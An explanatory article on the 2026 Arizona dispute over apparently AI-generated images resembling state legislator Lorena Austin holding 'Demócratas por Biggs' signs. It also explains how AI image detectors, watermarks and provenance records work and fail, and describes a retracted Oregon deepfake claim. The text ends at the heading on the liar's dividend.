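# The "Demócratas por Biggs" images and Lorena Austin's deepfake complaint (Arizona, September 2026)

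## Who are Lorena Austin, Andy Biggs and Turning Point?

Lorena Austin is a Democratic member of the Arizona House of Representatives. In early September 2026, two activists from the conservative group Turning Point posted images of a person who closely resembled Austin, holding Spanish-language signs for Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor. Rummel and Barchenger reported in *Arizona Democratic lawmaker* (2026) that Austin said the images were fake. The dispute began about two months before the November 3 election, in which Biggs was trying to unseat the Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs.

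A *deepfake* is an image, video or recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. A *likeness* is a person's recognisable appearance, even without a name attached. An ordinary photograph of a lookalike is not a deepfake.

### Lorena Austin and District 9

Austin represents Legislative District 9, which covers parts of Mesa and Tempe, just east of Phoenix. Arizona has 30 legislative districts. Each elects two state House members to two-year terms, and each voter may choose up to two candidates, according to the Citizens Clean Elections Commission's *2026 Voter Education Guide*, the state's official nonpartisan handbook for the primary.

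Austin is non-binary, and local reporters refer to them as "they". They come from Mesa and have sat in the House since 2023, according to *Lorena Austin* in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. They earned an associate degree at Mesa Community College in 2018 and a bachelor's degree at Arizona State University in 2020. Arizona List, a group that supports their re-election, says in its profile *Lorena Austin* that they are a fifth-generation Arizonan, that their grandparents ran a market in Mesa for more than twenty years, and that their late father, Philip A. Austin, was a civil rights attorney.

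In the House, Austin has served on the Commerce and Appropriations committees and as secretary of both the Latino Caucus and the LGBTQ+ Caucus, according to a fundraising page from States Win, another group that backs them. Their supporters most often cite $40 million in tuition aid for Arizona students. Run for Something's *Lorena Austin*, an endorsement page, credits Austin with having "secured" that money in their first term, through the Arizona Promise Program. This is campaign language, since Republicans controlled the legislature at the time and no single member of the minority party can appropriate $40 million. Austin's Latino Caucus post is more relevant to the pictures because, to anyone who recognised Austin, the images seemed to show an officer of that caucus asking Spanish speakers to vote for a Republican.

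District 9 is closely fought. In 2024 four candidates competed for its two House seats, and fewer than 3,500 votes separated first place from last. Austin came first with 39,041 votes, according to Branch Politics' *Arizona State Representative, District 9*. Seth Blattman, also a Democrat, took the second seat with 36,823, 928 more than the higher-placed of the two Republicans. A Copper Courier profile from that campaign, *Reps. Austin and Blattman prioritize local concerns over culture war*, said the pair were focusing on independent voters.

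Austin was running for re-election to the same House seat in November 2026, which matters because Arizona's deepfake laws refer specifically to candidates. *Legislative District 9*, a page from the Arizona Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee (ADLCC), presents Austin and Jacob Martinez as the Democrats running for the two seats. *Arizona Primary Election Update* (2026), published three days after the July 21 primary by Rose Law Group, an Arizona law firm that follows state politics, still listed Austin in the November field. *Jacob Martinez’ Political Makeover May Decide LD9 House Race* (Borrajero, 2026), published on September 25, two weeks after the news of Austin's complaint, names Austin, Martinez and the Republican Bradley Bettencourt as the candidates facing voters in November. Borrajero's article is openly hostile to both Democrats, but he had no reason to invent the line-up.

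None of these is the state's certified list of general-election candidates. The nearest official document, the Arizona Secretary of State's *Write-In and Withdrawn Candidates* (2026), lists no withdrawals, but it dates from June 2 and covers only the primary. The calendar is better evidence. Military and overseas voting was due to start on September 19, so the first ballots should already have gone out when Borrajero described the contest. Austin's name was therefore very likely on the ballot, although only the certified list would confirm it.

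The sources disagree about whether a second Republican, Sage Stroh, is in the race. The Secretary of State listed Stroh as a write-in candidate for the primary, and Rose Law Group included Stroh in the November race, but Borrajero called Bettencourt the only Republican.

### Andy Biggs and the race for governor

Biggs was a sitting member of Congress when he ran for governor. He had earlier been president of the Arizona Senate, according to *Liberty, Opportunity and Accountable Government*, a candidate guide from the Maricopa GOP, the Republican Party in the state's largest county. The guide lists his priorities as border security, lower taxes, school choice, water security and limits on government authority. He was first elected to Congress in 2016 and chaired the House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-line conservative Republicans, from 2019 to 2022. Those details come from CNN and Associated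 Press reports that the Democratic Governors Association quoted in *With Andy Biggs, "Arizona Republicans Once Again Nominate 2020 Election Deniers"*. The association works to elect Democrats and chose its quotations to hurt Biggs, but the dates and offices are public record.

Biggs is best known nationally for his part in the effort to reverse Donald Trump's defeat in the 2020 presidential election. MacDonald-Evoy (2026) described the main episodes in *Election deniers and conspiracy theorists top Arizona’s Republican nominees this year*, an article for the news site Arizona Mirror. Biggs spread doubt about the result and made unsupported claims of voter disenfranchisement. Rusty Bowers, then the Republican speaker of the Arizona House, said Biggs called him on the morning of January 6, 2021, and asked him to sign a letter calling for the state's electors to be decertified. Biggs then voted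 in Congress to reject Joe Biden's electoral votes from Arizona and other states. He also allegedly sought a pardon from Trump.

None of this stopped Biggs from winning the Republican primary on July 21, 2026, with Trump's backing. It was less helpful for November, when, as he acknowledged, he needed support from outside his party. In a televised debate before the primary, he argued that his record of bipartisanship would help him win over independents, and he named a handful of Democrats in Congress he had worked with. Barchenger covered the challenge to that argument in *Biggs' bipartisanship claim disputed*, published in the Arizona Republic on July 8. Whether any Democrats really liked Biggs was therefore already a campaign issue two months before the pictures appeared.

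His opponent, Hobbs, won her first term as governor in 2022 by 50.3 percent to 49.6, according to Ballotpedia's *A look at Arizona's secretary of state race*. She won again in November 2026, as Focal News reported in *Hobbs, Mayes, Fontes Win Reelection as Arizona Democrats Sweep Statewide Offices* (2026).

### The Turning Point groups

"Turning Point" is a family of organisations, and news reports often use one name for all of them. The oldest is Turning Point USA, a Phoenix-based nonprofit that Charlie Kirk co-founded in 2012 to promote conservative politics among students. Kirk led it until a gunman killed him in September 2025. Turning Point USA is a charity under federal tax law, so donors can deduct their gifts, but the organisation may not campaign for or against a candidate. Turning Point Action, founded in 2019, is a sister nonprofit under a different section of the tax code. Its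 donors cannot deduct their gifts, but it may take part in elections.

A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to elect or defeat candidates. Turning Point announced one for Arizona in December 2025, just after AmericaFest, its annual conference in Phoenix, according to *Turning Point USA launches new political action committee focusing on AZ* by the local television station ABC15. The station called it "Arizona PAC". The committee that paid for the "Democrats for Biggs" signs in 2026 is named Turning Point PAC - Arizona, and the two are almost certainly the same body. ABC15 credited the launch to Turning Point USA and did not mention Turning Point Action. Turning Point USA is a charity and cannot back candidates, so the committee has to be legally separate from it, even if they share staff, donors or branding. It is not clear from the coverage of the launch how much control Turning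 Point Action has over the committee.

The committee backed Biggs about seven months before Republican voters chose their nominee. Its stated goal was to put Republicans in all of Arizona's major political offices, and its organisers said their first task was to replace Hobbs with Biggs, who had already entered the race.

Turning Point had also been active in Austin's home city, Mesa, where it supported Dorean Taylor, who unseated city councilwoman Julie Spilsbury. Spilsbury is a Republican, but in 2024 she had endorsed two Democrats, Kamala Harris for president and Ruben Gallego for the US Senate. She told ABC15 that she was surprised by how much Turning Point had spent on a city council race against someone on its own side. Less than a year later, the group was advertising Democrats who were said to be endorsing Biggs.

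### Why support from Democrats and Spanish speakers was worth claiming

No party comes close to a majority of Arizona's voters. The table shows active registrations at the time of the July 2026 primary, from the Arizona Secretary of State's *State of Arizona Registration Report* (2026). "Other" is mostly independents, and the smaller parties are No Labels, the Libertarians and the Greens.

| Registration | Arizona | Share | District 9 | Share |
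|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 1,523,886 | 35.4% | 34,567 | 31.4% |
| Other | 1,490,185 | 34.6% | 41,069 | 37.3% |
| Democratic | 1,210,510 | 28.1% | 31,866 | 29.0% |
| Smaller parties | 81,973 | 1.9% | 2,536 | 2.3% |
| Total | 4,306,554 | | 110,038 | |

If every group had voted at the same rate and all Republicans and Democrats had stayed loyal to their parties, Biggs would have needed about two in five of the remaining voters to reach half the total, and Hobbs about three in five. Real turnout is never so even, but the estimate shows why both campaigns spent so much effort on independents. A Democrat who switched from Hobbs to Biggs would help him more than an independent who would otherwise have stayed at home, because the switch would move the margin by two votes instead of one.

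Enough Arizonans cross party lines to decide elections. In 2024 Trump carried the state with 52.2 percent of the vote, and on the same day Gallego, a Democrat, won the Senate race with 50.1 percent. Those shares total more than 100 percent, so if roughly the same people voted in both races, at least 2 percent of them chose both men, and the true figure was probably higher. Hobbs won in 2022 by less than one percentage point.

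Biggs also had reason to worry about Republican turnout and to seek votes elsewhere. Rose Law Group compared the 2024 and 2026 primaries in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix and Mesa and has almost three-fifths of the state's active voters. Republican ballots fell 18 percent, from about 434,000 to 357,800, while Democratic ballots rose 1 percent to about 300,800. The firm cautioned that primaries do not reliably predict general elections.

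Signs that say "Democrats for Biggs" may have been meant more for independents than for Democrats. An independent who had heard Biggs called an extremist might be reassured to see that some Democrats found him acceptable, and the message fit his argument that he was bipartisan. This is an inference from the state of the race, since Turning Point did not discuss tactics when it announced the committee.

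The Spanish version, "Demócratas por Biggs", was aimed at a narrower audience. The registration report sorts voters by party and place but not by ethnicity, so it has no official count of Latino voters. Estimates from around the 2024 election put Latinos at roughly a quarter of Arizonans eligible to vote. Many of them speak mainly English, and the number who prefer to read about politics in Spanish is smaller and harder to estimate. The Citizens Clean Elections Commission prints its voter guide in Spanish to help local governments comply with Section 203 of the federal Voting Rights Act, which requires election materials in a second language where enough voting-age citizens need them.

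## What was posted, and what did each side say?

The posts went up in the first days of September 2026. The public radio station KJZZ had reported on them by September 8, eight weeks before the election. On September 18, Gomez (2026) wrote in *Turning Point USA is Behind the "Democrats for Biggs" Signs*, published by the Phoenix LGBTQ news site LOOKOUT, that two Turning Point activists had posted the pictures "earlier this month".

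### What the posts showed

Gomez described an AI-generated image of someone who "looked very similar" to Austin, posing with Spanish-language "Democrats for Biggs" signs. Such signs did exist, and Beck (2026), in *Complaints filed against Turning Point's 'Democrats for Biggs' campaign signs*, reported complaints about both the Spanish and English versions. The printed signs named no Democrats who supported Biggs, but the image would have seemed to show a Democratic legislator who did, at least to people who recognized Austin.

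The exact captions are not established, and the reports identify the platform only as "social media". The best clue to the captions is the KJZZ story's web address, which refers to "fake posts" that "claim Democrats are backing Biggs". This suggests the posts presented the person in the picture as a Democrat who supports Biggs, whether or not they gave a name.

Gomez called the two people who posted the images "Turning Point activists" but did not name them when he described the images. "Activist" could mean an employee, a volunteer or someone who attends the group's events. Gomez wrote only that they posted the images, and either could have received the file from someone else. It is unclear whether they made the images themselves or knew that AI had made them.

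The posts had disappeared by September 18, though copies may have kept circulating. It is unclear whether the activists or the platform removed the posts, and whether this happened before or after KJZZ's report. There are no reliable figures for how many people saw them. Gomez mentioned a Reddit discussion in Chandler, a city near Mesa, that drew hundreds of comments, but it was about the physical signs at local intersections, so it doesn't indicate how many people saw the pictures.

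### One image or several?

The accounts disagree on how many pictures there were. The table compares their wording. It includes *Can Nez really win?* (L'Heureux, 2026), a September 9 edition of the state politics newsletter Arizona Agenda, and *There's a problem with these 'Democrats for Biggs' signs* (Swarner, 2026), a short item for the Copper Courier. The entries for KJZZ and the Phoenix television station 12News come from the web addresses of their stories.

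| Account | Date (2026) | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| KJZZ | September 8 | "fake posts" |
| L'Heureux | September 9 | "deepfakes" |
| Rummel and Barchenger | September 11 | "images" |
| 12News | by September 18 | "deepfake image" |
| Gomez | September 18 | "photos" of an AI-generated "image"; later "the images" |
| Swarner | September 30 | "an AI-generated photo" |

Some of these words are weaker evidence than others. L'Heureux's plural comes from a joke in a subheading, "deepfakes for Biggs is a sad campaign", and was probably not meant as a count. Swarner wrote three weeks after the first reports and credited LOOKOUT for new reporting on the signs, so her singular may not be independent of Gomez. LOOKOUT's Spanish version, *La letra pequeña detrás de “Demócratas por Biggs”* (Gomez, 2026), also mixes the plural "fotos" with the singular "imagen", but it is the same article, not a separate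 source.

The accounts are easiest to reconcile if the two activists each posted the same picture, or close variants of it. There would then be two posts and either one image or two, depending on how one counts, which would explain why Gomez used both the singular and the plural. But Rummel and Barchenger used the plural, which could equally mean that there were several different pictures. Only the original posts would settle the question.

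### Did any post name Austin?

The caption probably did not name Austin, though the evidence is thin. Gomez wrote that the image looked very similar to Austin. If the caption had named Austin, Gomez would probably have mentioned it, because the name would be a stronger ground for complaint than the resemblance. KJZZ also refers generally to Democrats backing Biggs and does not mention a particular legislator.

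Swarner went further, writing that someone posted the photo "claiming a progressive lawmaker was on board". Read literally, this means the post identified the person as a lawmaker, but it could also be a loose summary of what the picture implied to anyone who recognised Austin. Her item is only a few sentences long and quotes no caption, so Gomez's more careful description is the better guide.

With Austin's name attached, everyone who saw the post would have taken it as an endorsement of Biggs by a sitting Democratic legislator. Without the name, most viewers would have seen an unknown Democrat with a sign, and only those who recognised Austin, many of them in Austin's own district, would have taken it as Austin's endorsement.

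### Austin's denial and threat to sue

Austin responded quickly, according to Gomez, and said that the images were not of them. Austin also called the images fake, thus claiming both that they never posed with the signs and that AI made the pictures. Austin would know the first from their own experience but could not know the second in the same way, since a photograph of a lookalike would also show someone else.

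The second claim had some technical support. Gomez wrote that Austin made the denial "with the help of AI detection tools", which estimate whether AI made a file. He linked those words to KJZZ's story, so the station may have run the tools and Austin may have relied on the results.

Austin also threatened to sue Turning Point PAC for misusing their identity, according to Gomez, who cited a 12News story about the threat. The committee was behind the signs, but two individuals had posted the pictures. To hold the committee responsible, Austin would presumably have to connect it to those individuals, for example by showing that they worked for it or that it had supplied the image. Gomez described them as Turning Point activists, but that does not establish either connection. It is unclear which law Austin had in mind.

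### The replies from the Biggs campaign and Turning Point

The Biggs campaign told KJZZ that the posts were "not connected in any way to our campaign". On its face, this broad denial rules out the campaign having made, requested or approved the images. In those words, the campaign did not dispute Austin's account, defend the posts or criticise them.

The campaign's reply is consistent with the posts having come from Turning Point's side. A campaign may not control what a political committee supporting its candidate does, let alone what individual activists post. These accounts contain no evidence that the campaign knew about the pictures beforehand, but its statement is only the word of an interested party.

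It is unclear what Turning Point and the two activists said about the images. Gomez presented Austin's denial and the campaign's reply together, with no response from Turning Point alongside them. The deletion does little to show whether the picture was shared in good faith, because someone who had shared it believing it was real would have had as much reason to take it down as someone who had known it was fake.

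The signs stayed up after the posts were gone. Beck reported that the Arizona Secretary of State's Office had received complaints about the signs by September 21. L'Heureux (2026), in *The GOP’s sign shenanigans*, wrote that one complaint alleged that the notice showing who had paid for the signs was too small. That allegation does not depend on whether the pictures of Austin were fake.

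## How could anyone tell that AI made the images?

Austin's complaint claims that AI made the images and that the person in them is recognisably Austin. Software can help check the first claim. The second depends on how close the resemblance is, what the captions said, whether anyone can find the photographs used to make the image, and Austin's own account. Either claim could be true without the other, because an image generator can invent a person who looks like nobody in particular and a camera can photograph a lookalike.

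For many political fakes, only the first question matters. Tuquero (2026), in *This image of blue-haired ‘California voter’ is AI-generated*, checked a picture of a person supposedly stuffing a ballot box. The claim concerned an unnamed voter, so showing that AI had made the picture was enough to refute it. The same was true of a supposed security camera picture from the home of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, which Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Time-Stamped Surveillance Camera Footage From James Talarico's House* (2026) judged to be AI-generated. The Austin case is closer to that of a video of a man claiming to be Talarico's former student, which also raised the second question. The real Zyon Lewis said the man was not him, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026).

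### What did the tools find in Austin's case?

It is unclear which tools anyone used on the Austin images, who ran them or what results they gave. Gomez, who relied on KJZZ's report for this point, named no product and gave no score. It is also unclear whether the tools examined the original file, a copy saved from the post or a screenshot, and the version used can change the result.

His phrase "AI detection tools" is ambiguous, because journalists often use it for two kinds of tool. Most are AI detectors, which estimate whether AI made an image and are sometimes wrong. Others search for a watermark, a hidden signal that some image generators add to their output. A watermark match would be stronger evidence than a detector's score, and close to proof that a particular company's AI had produced or edited the file.

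According to Gomez, the tools also helped Austin clarify that the images "were not of them". AI detectors cannot establish that, because they do not compare the face in a picture with anyone's face. Swarner also called the photo AI-generated, but she described no test of her own, so her item does not add a second technical result.

### AI detectors

An AI detector is usually a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Its developers collect many real photographs and AI images and label each one. The network turns each image into a long list of numbers and combines them into a single score, say from 0 for "real" to 1 for "AI". For each image used in training, the software compares the score with the correct label and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. The developers then choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an image as AI. A lower threshold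 catches more AI images but also flags more real photographs.

The network learns on its own what to look for. It may pick up faint repeating patterns that a generator leaves when it builds a large image from a small one, or it may detect that the noise a camera sensor adds is missing. People often can't see these traces, so a detector can flag a picture that looks perfect to them.

The same freedom lets a detector learn differences that have nothing to do with AI. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt et al., 2024) examined a widely used training set in which the real photographs were saved as JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space, and the AI images were saved in a format that keeps it. Detectors trained on that set had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression instead of AI. Social media platforms compress nearly everything users upload, so a detector with this flaw would tend to mistake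 an AI image posted there for a photograph.

Detectors are also less accurate on images from generators that were not in their training data. A new model leaves different traces, and the detector may miss them until its developers retrain it. Nobody has said which generator made the Austin images, so a detector's published accuracy might not apply to them.

AI-image detectors can be badly wrong. In a case from December 2026, Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, tested fake pictures of President Trump kissing a woman whom posts identified as his assistant. ZeroGPT, a detector that ranks high in Google searches for such tools, rated the image "93% real", and a second detector also called it real with high confidence. But a watermark check found a hidden signal from OpenAI's image tools.

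The 93 percent was the network's score, not a measured chance that the picture was real. A score matches a real probability only if the developers have checked it against a large number of similar images. Novak separated two questions that Gomez had combined. He first reported that anyone who compared the woman with photographs of the assistant could see they were different people, then asked whether AI had made the images.

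### Watermarks

Google's SynthID adds an invisible watermark to AI-generated images. After the generator has produced an image, one neural network makes tiny changes to the colour values across the whole picture. A second network, trained together with the first, recognises the pattern. During training, the developers crop, compress and recolour the marked images so that the networks learn a pattern that survives these edits. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal et al., 2025) reported that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

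Ordinary users can run the check. In a guide for the 2026 primaries, The Texas Tribune told readers they could ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Google's AI had generated a piece of content. Novak's result shows that watermark checks are no longer limited to images made with Google's AI.

A match is strong evidence that AI was used, because an unmarked photograph is very unlikely to contain the pattern by accident. But it does not show that the whole scene is invented, since an AI tool may also mark a real photograph after only brightening the sky. This distinction would matter less in the Austin case, because a real photograph of Austin in which AI had replaced a blank poster with a Biggs sign would still be a deepfake.

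Finding no watermark is much less informative. Many generators add none, including some that people can download and run on their own computers. A check for one company's watermark also cannot rule out another company's tool. A determined person can also remove a watermark. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that needs no access to the watermark's detector. After the attack, even the most resistant watermark tested was detected only 43 percent of the time. Someone who wants to share a campaign picture quickly is unlikely to go to that trouble, so the choice of generator is probably the more important reason a check could miss an AI image here.

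### Provenance records

A provenance record comes with the file and describes its history. The main standard is from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Companies usually call the records "Content Credentials".

When a camera, editing program or AI generator that follows the standard saves an image, it writes statements about the file, such as which program made it, when, and whether that program used AI. It then calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image data, and signs the statements and the hash with a secret digital key. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature against a list of trusted signers. If both checks pass, the viewer knows that the named signer vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since.

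The record's reliability depends on the signer. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. A valid camera signature also does not show whether a scene was staged. If someone who looked like Austin had held a Biggs sign in front of a C2PA camera, the record would correctly describe the image as a photograph, but viewers could still mistake the person for Austin.

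More commonly, the record is lost, because it is stored alongside the image data and many platforms discard it when they process an upload. Platforms that keep it may not show it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of whether AI made a picture found on social media.

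### What happens when people share a picture

Once the posts were gone, any further checks would have had to use saved copies. The table shows how ordinary handling affects each kind of evidence.

| Handling | AI detector | Pixel watermark such as SynthID | C2PA record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Still returns a score, but resizing can blur the traces | Often survives | Lost, because a screenshot is a new file |
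| Compression | Weakens fine traces and can make errors more common | Usually survives unless the compression is heavy | No longer matches the image, if the platform keeps the record at all |
| Cropping | Leaves less to examine | Usually survives if enough of the picture remains | No longer matches, unless the editing program adds a new signed entry |

Some newer systems combine the two methods by keeping the provenance record on a server and marking the image with a watermark that points to it, so a viewer can recover the record from a screenshot. This works only if the generator's maker set it up in advance.

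For a screenshot of the Austin posts, the best first step would be a watermark check, because it is quick and a positive result would be hard to dispute. If it found nothing, a detector would be the next option. The original file would allow all three checks, and whoever made the image may still have it.

### How accurate are the tools, and how accurate are people?

Detectors do much better in their developers' tests than on pictures from real posts. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected 1,975 real and fake images that had circulated in 2024, mostly from social media and from users of a deepfake-checking service. They scored each detector on how reliably it ranked fakes above real images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Freely available detectors scored 45 percent lower on these images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better. The best image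 detector was right about 82 percent of the time, but still did worse than human forensic analysts.

*A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine existing detectors on about 26,000 images, in which the fakes were realistic enough to fool people. Almost all of the detectors classed most of the AI images as real. The set was deliberately difficult, so the result does not give an error rate for everyday pictures. But a political fake that people take for a photograph is closer to those images than to the easy ones in older tests.

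Sharing makes AI images harder to detect. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), Li and colleagues tested 17 detectors and 10 general AI models that can interpret pictures. Some of the test images had been shared on social media several times, and others had been redigitized by methods such as photographing a screen. With both kinds of image, the detectors showed weaknesses that had not appeared with clean files.

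People cannot reliably tell AI-generated images from real ones. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) analysed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They did best on portraits of people and worst on landscapes, so people may do slightly better than 62 percent on a picture like the one of Austin.

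Faces alone can be even harder to judge. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested 664 people. Without training, typical participants identified only 31 percent of the AI faces as fake, and people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces identified 41 percent. Both groups did worse than chance because they tended to judge the AI faces to be real. Five minutes of training on common flaws in AI faces raised the figures to 51 and 64 percent.

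Those flaws are becoming rarer. Bryan Heidorn, a University of Arizona professor quoted by the university, described extra fingers as a typical error that is disappearing as generators improve. The Texas Tribune suggested in its guide looking for duplicated people or objects in the background. Such a mistake is useful evidence that an image is fake, but an image without one could still be fake.

Turning Point's Spanish signs were real printed objects, so the Austin images could be checked in a way that most fakes can't. Anyone with a clear copy could compare the wording, typeface, spacing and small print with a photograph of an actual sign. An invented line of small print would be hard to explain unless the image was fabricated. A perfect match would prove little, because a person can give an image generator a photograph of the real sign to copy.

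The numbers above come from 2025 studies, and most of the test images were even older. Both generators and detectors had changed by September 2026, so 82 percent and 62 percent are not reliable estimates of how accurate a check on the Austin images would be. Novak's test shows that popular detectors could still fail completely in late 2026, but it covered only one set of pictures, so it doesn't provide a general error rate.

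Forensic examiners can do more than an online tool. A report carried by Michigan Public (2026) on a kidnapping case described how federal laboratories examine location data and pixels to judge whether evidence is authentic. Lestrange, an expert quoted in the report, called their tools "very effective" but said the work takes time. An election campaign leaves little time for this, and a screenshot of a post would normally lack the original's location data.

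### What is a positive result worth?

Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of AI images and wrongly flags 5 percent of real photographs. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any tool used on the Austin images. The chance that a flagged picture is AI-made also depends on how common AI images are among the pictures people check, so it can differ from 90 or 95 percent.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 pictures, half are AI-made. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 AI images and 50 of the 1,000 photographs. Of the 950 flagged pictures, 900 are AI-made, so a flagged picture has about a 95 percent chance of being AI-made.

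If instead only 5 percent of the 2,000 pictures are AI-made, the detector flags 90 of those 100 and 95 of the 1,900 real photographs. Of the 185 flagged pictures, 90 are AI-made, or about 49 percent. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but a flag is now slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

The general rule is

P(AI | flag) = (0.90 × p) / (0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of AI images before the test. Each flag multiplies the odds of AI by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. At 50 percent the starting odds are 1 to 1 and become 18 to 1. At 5 percent they start at 1 to 19 and become 18 to 19.

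A second detector would multiply the odds by 18 again if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In the 5 percent case, two flags would then mean about a 94 percent chance that AI made the image. But detectors are often trained on similar data and fail on the same pictures, as both of Novak's did, so a second matching result may add little to the first.

A starting point of five percent is probably much too low for the Austin images, because nobody picked them at random from a social media feed. Austin, who would know, denied ever posing with the signs. If that is true, the picture was not an ordinary photograph of Austin. It could have been a photograph of a lookalike, a photograph altered without AI, or an AI image. A Biggs supporter who looked very much like a local Democratic legislator would be quite a coincidence, and by 2026 an AI generator was the easiest way to make such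 a picture. So a flag from even a moderately good detector would have made AI by far the most likely explanation.

That argument uses Austin's word as evidence. Someone who doubted Austin would start with a lower probability that AI made the images and would need a stronger test, such as a watermark match, to reach the same conclusion.

### Does the picture show Austin?

No one stands in front of a camera for an AI image, so asking whether one shows Austin means asking either whether people would recognise Austin in it or whether its maker used Austin as the model. Both could be true, or only one, because a generator can produce a resemblance by chance, and a maker can try to copy someone and get a poor likeness.

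This also explains how Austin could say the images were not of them and still threaten to sue over the misuse of their identity. Austin may have meant that the picture copied their appearance, though they never posed for it.

Resemblance is the easiest part to test. People who know Austin could compare the picture with photographs of Austin, preferably mixed with pictures of similar-looking people to reduce the influence of suggestion. Face-matching software could make a similar comparison by turning each face into a list of numbers and measuring how far apart the lists are. A close match would support Gomez's description of someone who looked very similar to Austin, but it would not show that the resemblance was deliberate, and a lookalike could also match closely.

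The captions are probably less help, since the posts do not seem to have named Austin, and that puts more weight on the face.

A source photograph would be much better evidence of copying. Many generators let a user upload a picture of a person and ask for the same person in a new scene. If the image kept the pose, clothing or lighting of a published photograph of Austin, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence. The Texas Tribune recommended InVID-WeVerify, a free browser extension, for tracing where content came from. Such a search can fail if the generator changed everything except the face, or if the source photograph was private. The strongest evidence would be the maker's instructions to the generator and any pictures they uploaded, which the maker or the AI company might still have.

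The quickest check for an ordinary voter was to see what Austin said. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Protecting Arizona Voters From AI-generated Election Misinformation* advises people to check government officials' official accounts or trusted news sources, and to confirm that more than one source reports the same information. Austin's word is weaker evidence about how someone else made the picture, and politicians can get that wrong. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026) describes a case in which Democrats denounced a deepfake before the evidence for it collapsed.

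## Can a claim that something is a deepfake be wrong?

In October 2026, about six weeks after Austin's complaint, an Oregon news outlet reported that a viral video of a Democratic candidate was a deepfake. It retracted the story the next day because the events in the video had really happened.

### The Oregon flag video

Nafisa Fai, a commissioner in Washington County, just west of Portland, was running for chair of the county commission. On October 10 she spoke to young people at a community event in Minneapolis about hard work and ambition. Five days later End Wokeness, an X account with 3.9 million followers, posted a 26-second clip of her speaking with an American flag hanging upside down behind her. An inverted flag is a distress signal, and Americans also use it as a political protest. The account called the event a rally, noted that Fai was speaking Somali, and added, "These are not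 Americans." Fai came to the United States from Somalia as a teenager. Several accounts with millions of followers reposted the clip, commenters called for her deportation, and a woman confronted her about the flag at a candidates' forum that evening.

The Oregon Journalism Project interviewed Fai on October 16 and published *Deepfake of Washington County, Oregon, Candidate Goes Viral Nationwide* three days later. The story relied on two people's accounts and a second video. Fai said she would never display the flag that way, though she did not remember checking it before she spoke. Hoodo Mohamed, who had attended the event, said the flag was upright and recalled about a hundred flags there. The second video, a clip the outlet had received, showed the flag upright. The story mentions no forensic test.

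The outlet itself called the video a deepfake in that story's headline and first sentence, but Fai does not call it one in any of his quoted remarks. Other Democrats apparently made the same charge, since The Daily Chronicle put "Oregon Democrats" in its headline, but it is unclear who they were.

Other newsrooms soon repeated the claim. On the morning of October 20, the news site Lookout Eugene-Springfield published *Altered video of Oregon county commissioner candidate goes viral nationwide* (Rosenberg, 2026). Axios told its Portland readers about "a doctored video", according to *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’* (Slager, 2026), an opinion piece for the media news site Mediaite.

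But Somali TV Minnesota, a television channel, had recorded and broadcast the event, and its footage appeared to show Fai and other speakers in front of the inverted flag, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Oregon Democrat accused of campaigning in front of upside down flag wins*. Readers asked the Oregon Journalism Project why the two videos conflicted. The outlet obtained new images, found that the flag had been upside down, and took the story off its site. It explained the mistake and expressed regret in *Editor's Note, October 20*. Axios also withdrew its report.

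The original story's captions credited Fai with providing the clip with the upright flag, while the retraction said it came from a supporter of her campaign. A photo caption in The Daily Chronicle calls the image "manipulated". Slager called it AI-made, which would make the evidence against the supposed deepfake a deepfake itself, but the retraction does not say who altered it or how.

In an interview published on October 22, Fai said "mistakes do happen" and that she would have apologised. She denied standing in front of an inverted flag on purpose. She also denied sending the altered image, according to the interview's headline, which appears in a web address that Gibbs links to. She won by 745 votes, after trailing by about 5,000 on election night. The result doesn't show whether the deepfake claim helped her. The retraction came two weeks before election day, so voters had time to hear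 both the claim and the correction.

### Why the checks failed

The story could be wrong without anyone quoted in it lying. Fai was facing her audience, with the flag behind her. Mohamed may have been remembering the flags on the tables, which she also described. The only hard evidence was the clip, and it came from Fai's side of the dispute. A reporter who had looked for the television broadcast first would probably have caught the error.

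The Arizona Attorney General's advice to confirm a report with more than one source would not have helped much on the morning of October 20. The Oregon Journalism Project, Lookout and Axios all carried the claim, but Lookout was running the Project's article and Axios had relied on images from the Project, so all three reports depended on one clip.

The reputation of End Wokeness, the account that posted the video, also made the real footage seem fake. The original story noted that the account had helped spread false claims about Haitian immigrants eating pets. That was a fair reason to check the video, but an unreliable account can post real footage.

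Real footage can still mislead. The post described a talk to young people as a "rally", and Mohamed complained that someone had cut the clip to pick out certain English phrases. Her complaint about the editing could be right even though she was wrong about the flag. Calling the whole video a deepfake made that narrower objection harder to raise once the deepfake claim had failed.

### The liar's dividend

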